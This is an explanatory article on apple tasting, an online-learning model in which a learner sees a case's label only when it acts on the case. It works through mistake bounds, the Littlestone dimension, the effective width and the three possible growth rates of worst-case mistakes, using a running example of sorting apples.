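# Apple tasting: learning when only the risky action reveals the outcome

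## What is apple tasting, and what does the learner get to see?

Apple tasting is a problem in machine learning theory. A learner sees cases one at a time and must either act on each one or leave it alone. It finds out whether acting was right only when it acts. The name comes from treating each case as an apple whose skin the learner can see but whose flesh it can check only by biting. A learner that refuses a doubtful apple avoids the risk of eating a rotten one, but it doesn't find out whether that apple was good.

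Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) introduced and named the model in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, describe the toy problem behind the name, in which someone in a packaging plant has to learn to spot rotten apples by sight. A spam filter is in the same position with the messages it blocks, a lender with the applicants it turns down, and an employer with the candidates it never interviews. All of them can learn that an action is harmful only by taking it.

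### One round of the game

Play runs for a fixed number of rounds, written T. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, set out each round like this:

1. An apple arrives. The learner sees what it looks like, but not its label, which is 1 if the apple is good and 0 if it is rotten.
2. The learner predicts 1 or 0. Predicting 1 means tasting the apple, and predicting 0 means discarding it.
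3. If the learner predicted 1, the true label appears. If it predicted 0, nothing appears and the next apple arrives.

The prediction is the act. The learner has no way to guess "good" on paper and compare notes later, because to guess "good" is to eat the apple. It pays a loss of 1 for each mistake and nothing for a correct choice:

| Loss | Good apple (label 1) | Rotten apple (label 0) |
|---|---|---|
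| Learner tastes (predicts 1) | 0 | 1, a false positive |
| Learner discards (predicts 0) | 1, a false negative | 0 |

A false positive is a bite of a rotten apple, the harmful mistake. A false negative is a good apple in the bin, a missed benefit. What the learner sees follows a different pattern from what it pays:

| What the learner sees | Good apple | Rotten apple |
|---|---|---|
| Learner tastes | "good" | "rotten" |
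| Learner discards | nothing | nothing |

Most of the theory of online learning (learning from cases that arrive one after another) assumes full-information feedback, in which the true label appears after every prediction. Under full information, the bottom row of the second table would be the same as the top row. Apple-tasting feedback, also called one-sided feedback, differs only in what the learner sees, and the losses are identical. The learner still incurs a loss for every good apple it throws away, but it does not observe that loss.

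Assigning the same loss to both mistakes simplifies the problem, but it is a doubtful choice wherever tasting a bad apple does lasting damage. Grant and Leslie let the losses differ. Their taster also works for the seller, so tasting a good apple ruins something the plant could have sold, while tasting a rotten one keeps it off the market. The learner still gets a label only when it tastes, but the loss for tasting now applies to good apples. Raman and colleagues apply it to rotten apples, which is the more common version and the one in the tables above.

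### Five apples

Suppose apples are pale, half-red or red. Pale apples are always rotten and the others are always good, but the learner does not know this. Five apples arrive. The last column uses the notation of *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026), which puts a star in the learner's history wherever the learner predicted 0 and so did not see the label.

| Round | Apple | Learner's choice | True label | Record with full information | Record under apple tasting |
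|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | taste | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | pale | taste | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | half-red | discard | 1 | 1 | ★ |
| 4 | pale | discard | 0 | 0 | ★ |
| 5 | half-red | discard | 1 | 1 | ★ |

The learner has made three mistakes. It tasted a rotten apple in round 2 and threw away good apples in rounds 3 and 5, but its record contains only the first mistake. With full information, it would have seen in round 3 that half-red apples can be good, and it could have tasted the one in round 5.

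If half-red apples are rotten instead, the same five choices contain only one mistake, in round 2, but the apple-tasting record is identical. The learner therefore cannot tell from its record whether it has made one mistake or three. Seeing more apples won't help if it keeps discarding the half-red ones, because each discard adds only another star to the record.

### Rules, adversaries and regret

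To say how well a learner does, theorists need a set of candidate answers to measure it against. They call this set the hypothesis class, H. It contains rules, each of which labels every possible case 0 or 1. For the apples, a natural class has four rules, each of which draws a line somewhere on the scale from pale to red and calls everything on the redder side good:

| Rule | Pale | Half-red | Red |
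|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The version space is the set of rules that agree with every label seen so far. In the five-apple stream, the good red apple in round 1 removes D and the rotten pale apple in round 2 removes A, which leaves B and C. With full information, round 3 would remove C, leaving only B. Under apple tasting, both B and C remain after all five rounds.

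That matters for the simplest learning method, which the lecture notes *Online Learning* (Sutherland and Hu, 2025) call Consistent. The learner follows any rule in the version space until a label contradicts it. If every label is visible, each mistake eliminates at least the rule the learner was following, so the learner makes at most |H| − 1 mistakes, or three with four rules. The learner in the table could be using this method, with rule A for the first two rounds and rule C afterwards. But with one-sided feedback, no label will ever contradict C, so the learner can go wrong on every half-red apple in the stream, however many there are.

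The apples come from an adversary, a fictional opponent who chooses the cases and their order to make the learner perform as badly as possible. A guarantee against this adversary therefore holds for any sequence of apples, with no assumption about probabilities. Littlestone (1988) notes in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* that, as a result, nobody can say how early the mistakes will come, because the adversary can repeat one easy case for as long as it likes before presenting a hard one.

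An adversary with complete freedom over the labels could declare every prediction wrong, so something has to give. In the realizable setting the labels must all agree with some rule in H. The learner's score is then simply its number of mistakes in the worst case, and an upper limit on that number is a mistake bound. In compact notation, the worst case that Raman and colleagues define for a learner is

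$$M(T,H)=\sup_{h,\,\text{stream}}\mathbb{E}[K]$$

where K is the number of rounds, out of T, in which the learner's prediction differs from the label that the true rule h gives the apple. The supremum (the least upper limit) stands for the adversary, who chooses h from H and also the stream of apples. The expectation 𝔼 covers any coin flips on the learner's side.

In the agnostic setting the labels need not fit any rule. Perhaps some pale apples are good for reasons that have nothing to do with colour. It would be unfair to expect zero mistakes here, so the measure becomes regret, the learner's mistakes in excess of those of the best rule in H:

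$$R(T,H)=\sup_{\text{stream}}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[K]-\min_{h\in H}K_h\Bigr)$$

K again counts the learner's mistakes, and K_h counts the mistakes rule h would have made on the same apples. The adversary now picks both each apple and its label.

If the best rule makes 40 mistakes on a thousand apples and the learner makes 65, the learner's regret is 25. Raman and colleagues call a class learnable when some learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of apples, T, so that its average regret per apple shrinks towards zero as T grows.

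A learner may be deterministic or randomized. A deterministic learner's choice depends only on its history and the current apple, so an adversary who knows the algorithm can predict every choice. A randomized learner chooses a probability p of predicting 1, and the adversary may know p but not the outcome of the coin flip. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) gives the expected loss in a round as |y − p|, where y is the true label. A learner that tastes a suspicious apple with probability 0.1 therefore has an expected loss of 0.1 if the apple is rotten and 0.9 if it is good. Under apple-tasting feedback, p is also the probability that the learner sees the label.

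In the agnostic setting, a learner needs randomness even with full information. If two rules disagree about some apple, an adversary can show that apple in every round and declare each prediction wrong, so a deterministic learner makes T mistakes in T rounds. Exactly one of the two rules is right in each round, so together they make T mistakes and the better one makes at most T/2. The learner's regret is therefore at least T/2, which never becomes small relative to T. The argument fails against a randomized learner because the adversary cannot tell in advance which prediction it has to contradict.

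### The Littlestone dimension

Littlestone worked out exactly how many mistakes an adversary can force a deterministic learner to make in the realizable setting when the learner sees every label. The number depends only on the hypothesis class H and is now called its Littlestone dimension, L(H).

Its definition uses a tree of possible plays. Each branching point of the tree holds an apple, and the two branches below it stand for the labels 0 and 1. A path from the top to the bottom is therefore a list of apples with their labels. The class H shatters the tree if, for every path, some rule in H agrees with all the labels along it. L(H) is the depth of the deepest complete tree that H shatters, or infinity if there is no deepest one. The four apple rules shatter this tree of depth two:

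```
                    half-red
            rotten /        \ good
                  /          \
               red            pale
       rotten /  \ good  rotten /  \ good
             D    C            B    A
```

The adversary follows the tree, first showing a half-red apple. If the learner discards it, the adversary declares it good, moves down the right-hand branch and shows a pale apple, about which A and B disagree. If the learner tastes it, the adversary declares it rotten and shows a red apple, about which C and D disagree. Either way, the adversary can make the learner's next prediction wrong too while some rule still fits both labels, so it can force two mistakes.

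The class H cannot fit every path of a complete tree of depth three. Such a tree has eight paths, and each needs its own rule because any two paths give opposite labels to the apple where they split. H has only four rules, so L(H) = 2.

A learner can also limit the adversary to two mistakes. The halving algorithm, which Littlestone describes, predicts the label that most rules in the version space give. Each mistake removes at least half of the surviving rules, so two mistakes reduce four rules to one. In general, halving makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, which can be far more than necessary for a large class. Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm instead splits the version space into the rules that label the current apple 1 and those that label it 0, then predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. Each mistake lowers the dimension of the remaining rules by at least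 one, so the total number of mistakes never exceeds L(H).

Filmus and colleagues stress that the match is exact only for deterministic learners in the realizable setting. For randomized learners, they replace the depth of the tree with half its average depth along a random path. For the four apple rules, this gives one expected mistake instead of two.

A simple class can have a large dimension. Sutherland and Hu take the same kind of rule, a single cut-off, on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. The adversary always shows a point halfway between the highest one it has labelled 0 and the lowest one it has labelled 1, and declares the prediction wrong. Some cut-off always fits the labels given so far, so the adversary can continue forever and L(H) is infinite. The problem would be easy with four shades of apple, but with infinitely many, the adversary can force any deterministic learner to make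 unlimited mistakes, even if the learner sees every label.

These upper limits all depend on each mistake shrinking the version space. Under apple-tasting feedback, a false positive still shrinks it, because the learner bites the apple and sees the 0, but a false negative does not, because the learner discards the apple without seeing its label. The halving algorithm can therefore discard a good half-red apple, keep all four rules, and repeat the same mistake until the end of the stream.

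With so few rules, a simple fix is to taste whenever any rule in the version space calls the apple good. In the realizable setting, this learner never discards a good apple, and each rotten apple it tastes removes at least one rule. In the worst case, it tastes a rotten pale apple, then a rotten half-red one, then a rotten red one, and so makes three mistakes.

No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than three mistakes over nine or more rounds, whereas the limit was two when every label was visible. The adversary shows pale apples until the learner tastes one, and that one is rotten. It then does the same with half-red apples and with red ones, so a learner that tastes one of each kind makes three mistakes. If the learner refuses three in a row of any kind, the adversary declares all three good, and each refusal is a mistake.

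## How many extra mistakes does one-sided feedback cause?

With the four apple rules, one-sided feedback raises the worst case from two mistakes to three. With a larger class, the gap can be much wider and can grow with the number of apples, T. Helmbold and colleagues showed that, in the realizable setting, if a learner would make only a few mistakes when it sees every label, there is an apple-tasting learner whose mistakes grow no faster than the square root of T. For some classes, no learner can achieve slower growth. A longer journal version of their 1992 paper appeared in 2000.

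The analysis relates apple tasting to a model with full information, where the two kinds of mistake are counted separately. In that model, M+ is an upper limit on the learner's false positives and M− is an upper limit on its false negatives. An ordinary mistake bound adds the two together, but apple tasting needs separate limits because the learner finds out about only its false positives.

### Converting a full-information learner

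Raman and colleagues give a short proof of the main upper bound. Take a deterministic learner that expects to see every label and has limits M+ and M−, and put it inside an apple taster. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The taster runs the inner learner on the apple and gets a prediction of 1 or 0.
2. If the prediction is 1, the taster bites.
3. If the prediction is 0, the taster flips a biased coin. With probability p it bites anyway, and otherwise it discards the apple.
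4. After any bite, the taster gives the apple and its label to the inner learner. After a discard it gives nothing, and the inner learner continues as if that apple had never arrived.

A bite in step 3 is an exploratory taste. The current rule would discard the apple, but the taster eats it to see the label.

Step 4 is valid even though the inner learner is designed to see every label. The learner's mistake limits hold for any stream that fits some rule in the class, and deleting apples from such a stream leaves it consistent with the same rule. The inner learner therefore makes at most M+ false positives and M− false negatives on the apples whose labels it receives, however many are missing.

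The taster can go wrong in these ways:

- **It bites a rotten apple because the inner learner predicted 1.** The taster always sees the label in this case, so this happens at most M+ times.
- **It bites a rotten apple while exploring.** The coin can call for a bite in at most T rounds, each time with probability p, so the expected number is at most pT.
- **It discards a good apple.** Whenever the inner learner predicts 0 for a good apple, the taster has a chance p of biting it. If it bites, the inner learner gets a 1 where it predicted 0, which uses up one of its M− false negatives. Once it has used them all, it never calls a good apple rotten again. Each discovery takes 1/p such apples on average, so the taster expects to throw away at most M−/p good apples.

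An exploratory taste of a good apple is a mistake for the inner learner but not for the taster, which has just eaten a good apple. Writing K for the taster's mistakes, as before, the total is

$$\mathbb{E}[K]\le M_+ + pT + \frac{M_-}{p}$$

A higher p means more rotten apples eaten for the sake of information, and a lower p means a longer wait before the taster finds out that it has been throwing away good ones. The derivative with respect to p is T − M−/p², which is zero at p = √(M−/T). At that point the last two terms both equal √(T·M−), so

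$$\mathbb{E}[K]\le M_+ + 2\sqrt{T\,M_-}$$

(If M− is greater than T, this p would be greater than 1, but then the bound exceeds T and any learner satisfies it.)

Suppose 10,000 apples arrive and the inner learner makes at most one false negative. Then p = 0.01, and the taster expects about 100 exploratory tastes and at most about 100 missed good apples. With every label visible, the inner learner would have missed one. Changing p in either direction makes the guarantee worse:

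| p | Exploratory tastes | Good apples missed (at most) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |

The table counts the two mistakes equally. If biting a rotten apple is worse than discarding a good one, a lower p would be better. The figures are also averages. With p = 0.01, there is about a 5% chance that the taster discards 300 good apples before it bites one.

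With a million apples instead of 10,000, p falls to 0.001 and the sum rises to 2,000. That is ten times as many mistakes on a hundred times as many apples, so the learner's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. The total still grows without limit, whereas with full information it would stay at M+ + 1.

A taster that doesn't know T in advance can use p = √(M−/t) in round t. The exploratory tastes then add up to at most 2√(T·M−). Because p never falls below √(M−/T), the missed apples still add up to at most √(T·M−). Not knowing T therefore raises the factor on √(T·M−) in the mistake bound from 2 to 3.

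### When only one kind of apple is good

For some classes, no learner can avoid the square root, even by exploring more cleverly than flipping a coin. Suppose there is no limit to the number of kinds of apple, and exactly one kind is good. Each rule in the class labels one kind as good and the rest as bad.

With full information, the learner can discard everything until a discarded apple turns out to be good, then taste only that kind. It makes one mistake, a false negative, so M+ = 0 and M− = 1. The conversion turns this learner into an apple taster that makes at most 2√T mistakes on average, or 200 for 10,000 apples.

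To show that no learner can do much better, let the adversary divide the 10,000 apples into 100 blocks. Each block contains 100 identical apples, and each block has its own kind. The adversary can go through the blocks in order and calculate, from the learner's algorithm, how likely the learner is to bite at least one of the hundred apples in a block, supposing that everything before it was rotten. It then labels the apples against the learner's habit:

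- If there is a block in which that probability is below one half, the adversary makes the kind in the earliest such block the good one. The learner has a better than even chance of throwing away all 100 apples, so it expects more than 50 mistakes in that block alone.
- If the probability is at least one half in every block, the adversary makes all 10,000 apples rotten. The good kind is then one that never arrives, so the labels still fit a rule in the class. The learner expects at least half a rotten bite per block, which comes to at least 50 mistakes over 100 blocks.

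Either way, the learner makes at least 50 mistakes on average. The same argument for T apples, split into √T blocks of √T apples each, gives a minimum of ½√T. The best possible average for 10,000 apples is therefore between 50 and 200, and the number of mistakes must grow at least in proportion to √T.

The argument works because a discarded block leaves the same 100 stars in the record whether its apples were good or rotten. To rule out the bad case, the learner has to bite at least one apple of every new kind that recurs, and the adversary can keep bringing new kinds.

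The learner doesn't need randomness for this class. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, note that Helmbold and colleagues already had a deterministic learner for it. Raman and colleagues give another. With 10,000 apples, it discards the first 100 of each kind, then tastes the next one to learn whether that kind is good. It misses at most 100 apples of the good kind. It tastes a rotten kind only on that kind's 101st appearance, and at most 99 kinds can appear that often among 10,000 apples. It therefore makes at most 199 mistakes.

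The number of mistakes also depends on how many new kinds appear. If there were only 20 kinds, a learner could taste one of each and make at most 19 mistakes, no matter how long the stream was.

### When only one kind of apple is rotten

With the labels swapped, exactly one kind is rotten and all the others are good. The learner tastes every apple until it bites a rotten one, and after that it discards that kind. It makes at most one mistake, however long the stream is.

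With full information, the two classes are equally hard, since both have a Littlestone dimension of 1. Under apple tasting, the class with one rotten kind still leads to only one mistake, because a learner that assumes an apple is probably good will bite it and see its label. The class with one good kind forces at least ½√T mistakes, because the learner doesn't see the labels of apples it discards as probably rotten.

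The conversion gives the same answer. The learner that tastes everything has M+ = 1 and M− = 0, so p = 0 and the bound is exactly 1. This learner doesn't need to explore because it never throws away a good apple.

### A lower bound for any class

Helmbold and colleagues also proved a lower bound that applies to every class, which Raman and colleagues restate. Suppose that even with every label visible, an adversary can push any deterministic learner into at least M+ false positives or at least M− false negatives. Then for every apple taster, randomized or not, there is a stream on which its expected number of mistakes is at least

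$$\frac12\min\Bigl\{\frac12\sqrt{T\,M_-},\;M_+\Bigr\}$$

In the upper bound, M+ and M− are mistake limits that some learner stays within, whereas in the lower bound, no learner can stay below both.

According to Raman and colleagues, the proof reverses the conversion by turning a randomized apple taster into a deterministic full-information learner. The block argument suggests how to build such a learner from any apple taster. For each new apple, the learner calculates the chance that the taster would bite at least once if given k copies of that apple in a row. It predicts 1 if that chance is at least one half and 0 otherwise, and it updates its record only after a mistake.

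This learner is deterministic, so by assumption the adversary can force it to make M+ false positives or M− false negatives. The taster then receives a stream containing k copies of each apple that the learner got wrong. For each of the learner's false positives, the taster bites a rotten copy with probability at least 1/2, which adds at least half a mistake to its expected total. For each false negative, it throws away all k good copies with probability greater than 1/2, which adds more than k/2. The taster therefore expects to make at least M+/2 mistakes or at least kM−/2.

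Setting k = ½√(T/M−) makes kM−/2 equal to ¼√(T·M−), the first term of the bound. The blocks then fit into T rounds, up to rounding, because if M+ is larger than ½√(T·M−), we can reduce it to that value without changing the minimum.

The two one-kind classes are useful checks on the bound. When only one kind is good, a full-information learner can avoid false negatives only by tasting every new kind, and the adversary can bring any number of rotten kinds. So M− is 1 and M+ can be very large. For 10,000 apples the bound is 25, half what the direct argument gave. When only one kind is rotten, a learner that tastes everything makes at most one false positive and no false negatives, so M+ is at most 1 and the bound is half a mistake.

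Raman and colleagues point out a practical drawback of these two bounds. Both depend on whether an algorithm with certain properties exists, so nobody can determine the answer directly from the class. To replace the bounds, they defined the effective width, a number that depends only on the rules.

### Choosing which mistakes to make

Only M− is multiplied by T in the upper bound. A learner with many false positives and no false negatives can therefore be a better starting point than one that makes fewer mistakes overall. The four apple rules show this. Here are three full-information learners for them, together with what the conversion guarantees over 10,000 apples:

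| Full-information learner | M+ | M− | Most mistakes with every label visible | Guarantee under apple tasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes if any surviving rule says good | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Discards pale apples and tastes the rest, and if a half-red one is rotten, discards red ones too until one proves good | 1 | 1 | 2 | 201 |
| Tastes only if every surviving rule says good | 0 | 3 | 3 | 346 |

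The learner in the middle row is the best of the three when it sees every label, but when used as the inner learner of an apple taster, its guarantee is 67 times worse than the top-row learner's.

This makes it useful to know which pairs of M+ and M− are achievable for a given class. Helmbold and colleagues give a strategy for trading false positives against false negatives with full information, which they describe as exactly optimal, including constants, from one perspective. *On-Line Learning with Linear Loss Constraints* (Littlestone and Long, 1993) studies the more general problem in which a learner must satisfy a constraint on the two counts, and describes an optimal algorithm for it.

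Suppose a learner may make at most a false positives and b false negatives. It can safely predict 1 for an apple if the rules that call the apple rotten are learnable with at most a − 1 false positives and b false negatives. It can safely predict 0 if the rules that call the apple good are learnable with at most a false positives and b − 1 false negatives. If neither prediction is safe, the adversary can force the learner past these limits, so they were too low to begin with. A learner that always makes a safe prediction stays within the limits. Checking whether a prediction is safe takes a lot of computation, because each check requires further checks on smaller sets of rules.

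Helmbold and colleagues also report nearly optimal apple-tasting algorithms for several standard classes, including disjunctions and conjunctions of n yes-or-no features. The conversion alone shows how different these two classes are.

A disjunction is a rule of the form "the apple is good if it has at least one of these features". Suppose there are ten features and the learner doesn't know which ones count. It can start by assuming that all ten do and taste any apple that has at least one feature still on its list. If the apple is rotten, none of its features can count, so the learner crosses them all off. It never crosses off a feature that does count, so it never discards a good apple. Each rotten apple it tastes lets it cross off at least one feature, so it makes at most ten mistakes, however many apples it sees.

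A conjunction is a rule of the form "the apple is good only if it has all of these features". The learner for conjunctions starts by requiring all ten features and drops any that a good apple turns out to lack. It never bites a rotten apple, but it can make up to ten false negatives. Over 10,000 apples, the conversion guarantees at most 632 mistakes on average.

That number is probably not the best possible, but no learner can bring it down to ten. There are 252 combinations of exactly five of the ten features, and for each one, the conjunction of its five features labels it good and the other 251 rotten. The class therefore contains a copy of the one-good-kind problem with more than enough kinds for the 100 blocks, so the adversary can force at least 50 expected mistakes.

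### Advice from experts

The same trade helps when the learner relies on advice. Suppose n experts each predict 1 or 0 for every apple, and one of them, whom the learner can't identify, is always right. If the learner sees every label, it can treat the experts as rules and run the halving algorithm, which makes at most ten mistakes with 1,024 experts. Any of the ten could be false negatives. The conversion guarantees at most about 642 mistakes over 10,000 apples.

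A more adventurous learner predicts 1 whenever at least a fraction α of the surviving experts do. Each false positive removes at least that fraction of the survivors, and each false negative removes all but less than that fraction. The two limits are therefore

$$M_+\le\frac{\ln n}{\alpha},\qquad M_-\le\frac{\ln n}{\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

If α is one sixteenth, two false negatives are enough to cut 1,024 experts to fewer than four, and a third is impossible. The learner may bite as many as 107 rotten apples on the experts' advice, but the mistake bound under apple tasting falls from 642 to about 390. With full information, this would be a poor choice of α, because it raises the possible number of mistakes from ten to 107.

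Choosing α to balance the two costs for general n and T gives a bound of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{T\log n}{\log (T/\log n)}}$$

According to Chase and Mehalel, Helmbold and colleagues showed that, for a range of n and T, no randomized learner can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. The result assumes that one expert is always right and that the experts' predictions are fixed in advance. The bound improves on halving's √(T log n) by only a factor of the square root of a logarithm, so using the advice more sensibly reduces the number of mistakes but doesn't stop it from depending on T.

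### Apples that arrive at random

All of these bounds hold even when an adversary chooses the apples. Helmbold and colleagues also analysed a simpler conversion for apples that arrive at random. With random arrivals, the learner can explore first and then stop exploring, which is a poor plan against an adversary.

In the class with one good kind, suppose each of the 10,000 apples is drawn independently from the same mixture of kinds. The learner tastes the first 60 apples, regardless of kind. After that it tastes only the kind it has found to be good, if any, and discards the rest. It bites at most 60 rotten apples. If the good kind is common, it will almost certainly appear among the first 60, and the learner will make no more mistakes. If it doesn't appear, it is probably rare, so discarding it loses few good apples. The worst case is a good kind that makes up about one apple in 61, where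 the learner expects to miss about 60 good apples. The expected total is therefore at most about 120 mistakes, compared with the 200 that the conversion guarantees against an adversary.

An adversary would show this learner 60 rotten apples and then good ones for the remaining 9,940 rounds, and the learner would discard all the good ones.

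## Which sets of rules can be learned with few mistakes, and which cannot?

Over 10,000 apples, an adversary can force at least 50 expected mistakes when one kind is good and all the others are rotten. When one kind is rotten and all the others are good, the learner never needs to make more than one mistake. Both classes of rules have a Littlestone dimension of 1, so the Littlestone dimension can't predict how hard a class is under apple-tasting feedback. Raman and colleagues define a number that does predict this, using the same adversary's tree but treating its good and rotten labels differently.

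### Why the Littlestone dimension misses the difference

For the class with one good kind, the tree can start with an apple of kind 1. If the adversary labels it rotten, all the rules but one survive, and the adversary can go on to kind 2, kind 3 and so on. If the adversary labels it good, only one rule survives. That rule fixes every later label, so the tree cannot branch again on that side. A complete tree must have the same depth on every path, so the short branch on the good side limits the whole tree to depth one.

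In the mirror class, each rule has exactly one rotten kind. If an apple is rotten, only one rule remains and that branch of the tree ends, while a good apple leaves all the other rules. The deepest complete tree therefore again has depth one.

In both classes, the adversary can stay on the long branch as long as it likes. In the mirror class, that branch consists of good apples, which the learner tastes anyway. In the class with one good kind, it consists of rotten apples, which the learner discards, so the learner doesn't see when the adversary leaves the branch.

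The number of mistakes therefore depends on how long the adversary can keep labelling apples rotten while a good label remains possible at every step. A complete tree does not count a long rotten branch if the good branches beside it are short, because all its branches must have the same length.

### Apple trees and the effective width

An apple tree of width w and depth d is a complete tree of depth d with each path cut off as soon as it contains w good labels. If w is at least d, the tree stays complete. Shattering is defined as it is for complete trees.

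The four colour rules shatter this apple tree of width 1 and depth 3:

```
 pale ------ good ---> A
   |
 rotten
   |
 half-red -- good ---> B
   |
 rotten
   |
 red ------- good ---> C
   |
 rotten
   |
   D
```

Every path stops at its first good label, so the tree has only four paths, and some rule fits each one. The deepest complete tree that the colour rules shatter has depth two.

The Apple Littlestone dimension at width w, written AL_w(H), is the depth of the deepest apple tree of width w that H shatters, or infinity if H shatters such trees of every depth. There are only four colour rules, and each path in a shattered tree needs its own rule. For these rules AL₁ is 3, because a width-1 tree of depth four has five paths. AL₂ is 2. The colour rules shatter the width-2 tree of depth two, which is the complete tree with half-red at the top, but the width-2 tree of depth three has seven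 paths.

The effective width, W(H), is the smallest w for which AL_w(H) is finite. The colour rules have an effective width of 1.

Raman and colleagues prove several facts that connect these numbers to the Littlestone dimension:

- AL_w never rises as w grows. Cutting the paths of a wide tree sooner gives a narrower tree of the same depth, so any depth that H can reach at a large width it can also reach at a smaller one.
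- If L(H) is finite, AL_w equals L(H) for every w above L(H). An apple tree of width and depth L(H) + 1 is complete, and H cannot shatter it. The effective width is therefore at most L(H) + 1.
- If L(H) is infinite, so is W(H). H then shatters complete trees of every depth, and cutting them gives apple trees of every width and depth.

For the class with one good kind, AL₁ is infinite. The adversary can place kinds 1, 2, 3 and so on along the branch where every label is rotten, and at each step the rule for that kind fits a good label after the earlier rotten ones. At width 2, any tree deeper than one level has a path that starts with two good labels. These two apples must be of different kinds, because the tree also needs a path on which the first is good and the second is rotten. Each rule in the class has only one good kind, so AL₂ is 1 and the effective width is 2.

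For the mirror class, one rotten apple identifies the rule, so a width-1 tree stops at depth one. AL₁ is therefore finite and the effective width is 1, so the effective width distinguishes the two classes.

If up to k kinds can be good, the same reasoning gives a Littlestone dimension of k and an effective width of k + 1. (The appendix in which Raman and colleagues work this out gives AL at width k + 1 as 0. Their own general result makes it k, and the effective width is the same either way.)

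### Three possible rates

The main theorem for the realizable setting bounds the expected mistakes of the best randomized apple taster from both sides. Writing M(T) for that number, and leaving out the (H) after each dimension:

$$\frac18\min\Bigl\{\max\bigl\{\sqrt{(W-1)\,T},\;L\bigr\},\;T\Bigr\}\;\le\; M(T)\;\le\; AL_W+2\sqrt{(W-1)\,T}$$

If W is 1, the square roots vanish and the upper bound no longer contains T. If W is finite and at least 2, both sides grow as √T. If W is infinite, the upper bound is empty and the lower one is T/8. This leaves three possibilities:

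| Effective width | How the worst-case mistakes grow with T | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They stay below a constant | One rotten kind |
| 2 or more, but finite | In proportion to √T | One good kind, with no limit on the number of kinds |
| Infinite | In proportion to T | A single cut-off on a continuous scale |

No class has mistakes that grow like log T or like the cube root of T. With full information, growth like the square root of T is also impossible, so a class either has a constant mistake bound or forces mistakes in proportion to T.

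The classes in the bottom row are exactly those that cannot be learned with full information, since W is infinite only when L is infinite. In the realizable setting, one-sided feedback therefore never makes a learnable class unlearnable. At worst, the number of mistakes grows as √T instead of staying constant.

The table below lists the upper bound for several classes over 10,000 apples. The first row has three shades of apple, and the last has a continuous range of shades. In the other rows, the number of kinds is unlimited.

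| Class | L | W | AL at width W | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four colour rules | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| One rotten kind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Up to four rotten kinds | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| One good kind | 1 | 2 | 1 | 201 |
| Up to four good kinds | 4 | 5 | 4 | 404 |
| A cut-off on a continuous scale | infinite | infinite | none | none |

The second and third rows have the same Littlestone dimensions as the fourth and fifth. Raman and colleagues observe that classes whose rules rarely output 0 can be as easy under apple tasting as with full information, but that many simple classes are not like that.

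Only three rates are possible when the adversary chooses the order of the apples, but Devale and colleagues find four when the learner chooses it.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) studies a problem in which a rule may allow more than one label for a case, and the same three rates hold there up to logarithmic factors. Apple tasting translates into that problem if a good apple allows only the label 1 and a rotten apple allows both labels. The label 1 can then stand for "no feedback", because it is allowed either way. A learner for the translated class gives an apple taster with the same mistake bound, but there is no simple way to convert an apple taster back.

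### A learner with a limited number of false negatives

The upper bound comes from the conversion described above, which needs a full-information learner with known limits on its false positives and false negatives. Helmbold and colleagues' method for finding such a learner must check at every step whether a suitable learner exists for what remains. Raman and colleagues replace that check with a comparison of two dimensions.

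Their learner starts with an allowance w, which can be any width for which AL_w(H) is finite. It sees every label, and each round goes as follows:

1. If all the rules in the version space agree on the apple, the learner predicts the label they give.
2. If they disagree, the learner computes AL_w twice, once for the whole version space and once for only those rules that call the apple rotten. It predicts 1 if the second number is smaller and 0 if the two are equal.
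3. The label arrives, and the learner removes the rules that got it wrong.
4. If the learner predicted 0 and the apple was good, it lowers w by one.

The comparison in step 2 measures how much the learner would gain from a rotten label. If that label would reduce the problem's depth, the learner can risk wrongly calling the apple good. If the depth would stay the same, the learner would gain nothing from a false positive, so it predicts 0.

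This learner makes at most AL_w(H) false positives and at most w − 1 false negatives. The bound on false positives comes from tracking AL_w of the version space, with w at its current value. After a false positive, only the rules that label the apple rotten remain. The learner predicted 1 because those rules had a smaller AL_w than the whole version space, so AL_w falls by at least one. It starts at AL_w(H) and cannot go below zero, so the bound holds provided AL_w never rises between false positives.

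A false negative is the only event that might raise it, since the learner then lowers w and a class can shatter deeper trees at a smaller width. Suppose the number was d before the false negative and rose above d afterwards. Two things would then be true:

- The rules that call the apple good, which are the ones that survive, would shatter an apple tree of width w − 1 and depth d.
- The rules that call it rotten would shatter one of width w and depth d, because the learner predicted 0 and so AL_w was no smaller for those rules than for the whole version space.

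We can put the current apple on top, with the first tree under its good label and the second under its rotten label. This gives an apple tree of width w and depth d + 1 that the version space shatters. That contradicts the assumption that d was the greatest depth, so the number cannot rise.

False negatives are limited because the learner never discards a good apple once the allowance has fallen to 1. Suppose the surviving rules disagree about an apple. We can take the deepest width-1 tree shattered by the rules that call the apple rotten, put the apple on top, and place any rule that calls it good on the short branch. The full version space shatters this new tree, which is one level deeper. The rules that call the apple rotten therefore have a smaller AL₁ than the full version space, and the learner predicts 1. As a result, it tastes whenever any surviving rule calls the apple good.

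With one good kind and an allowance of 2, the learner discards every new kind, because a rotten label rules out only one of infinitely many rules and leaves AL₂ at 1. Discarding the first good apple is a false negative, after which only one rule remains. The conversion for this class in the previous section started from the same learner.

Placing the learner inside the apple taster means substituting AL_w(H) for M+ and w − 1 for M− in the conversion's bound, which gives

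$$M(T)\le AL_w(H)+2\sqrt{(w-1)\,T}$$

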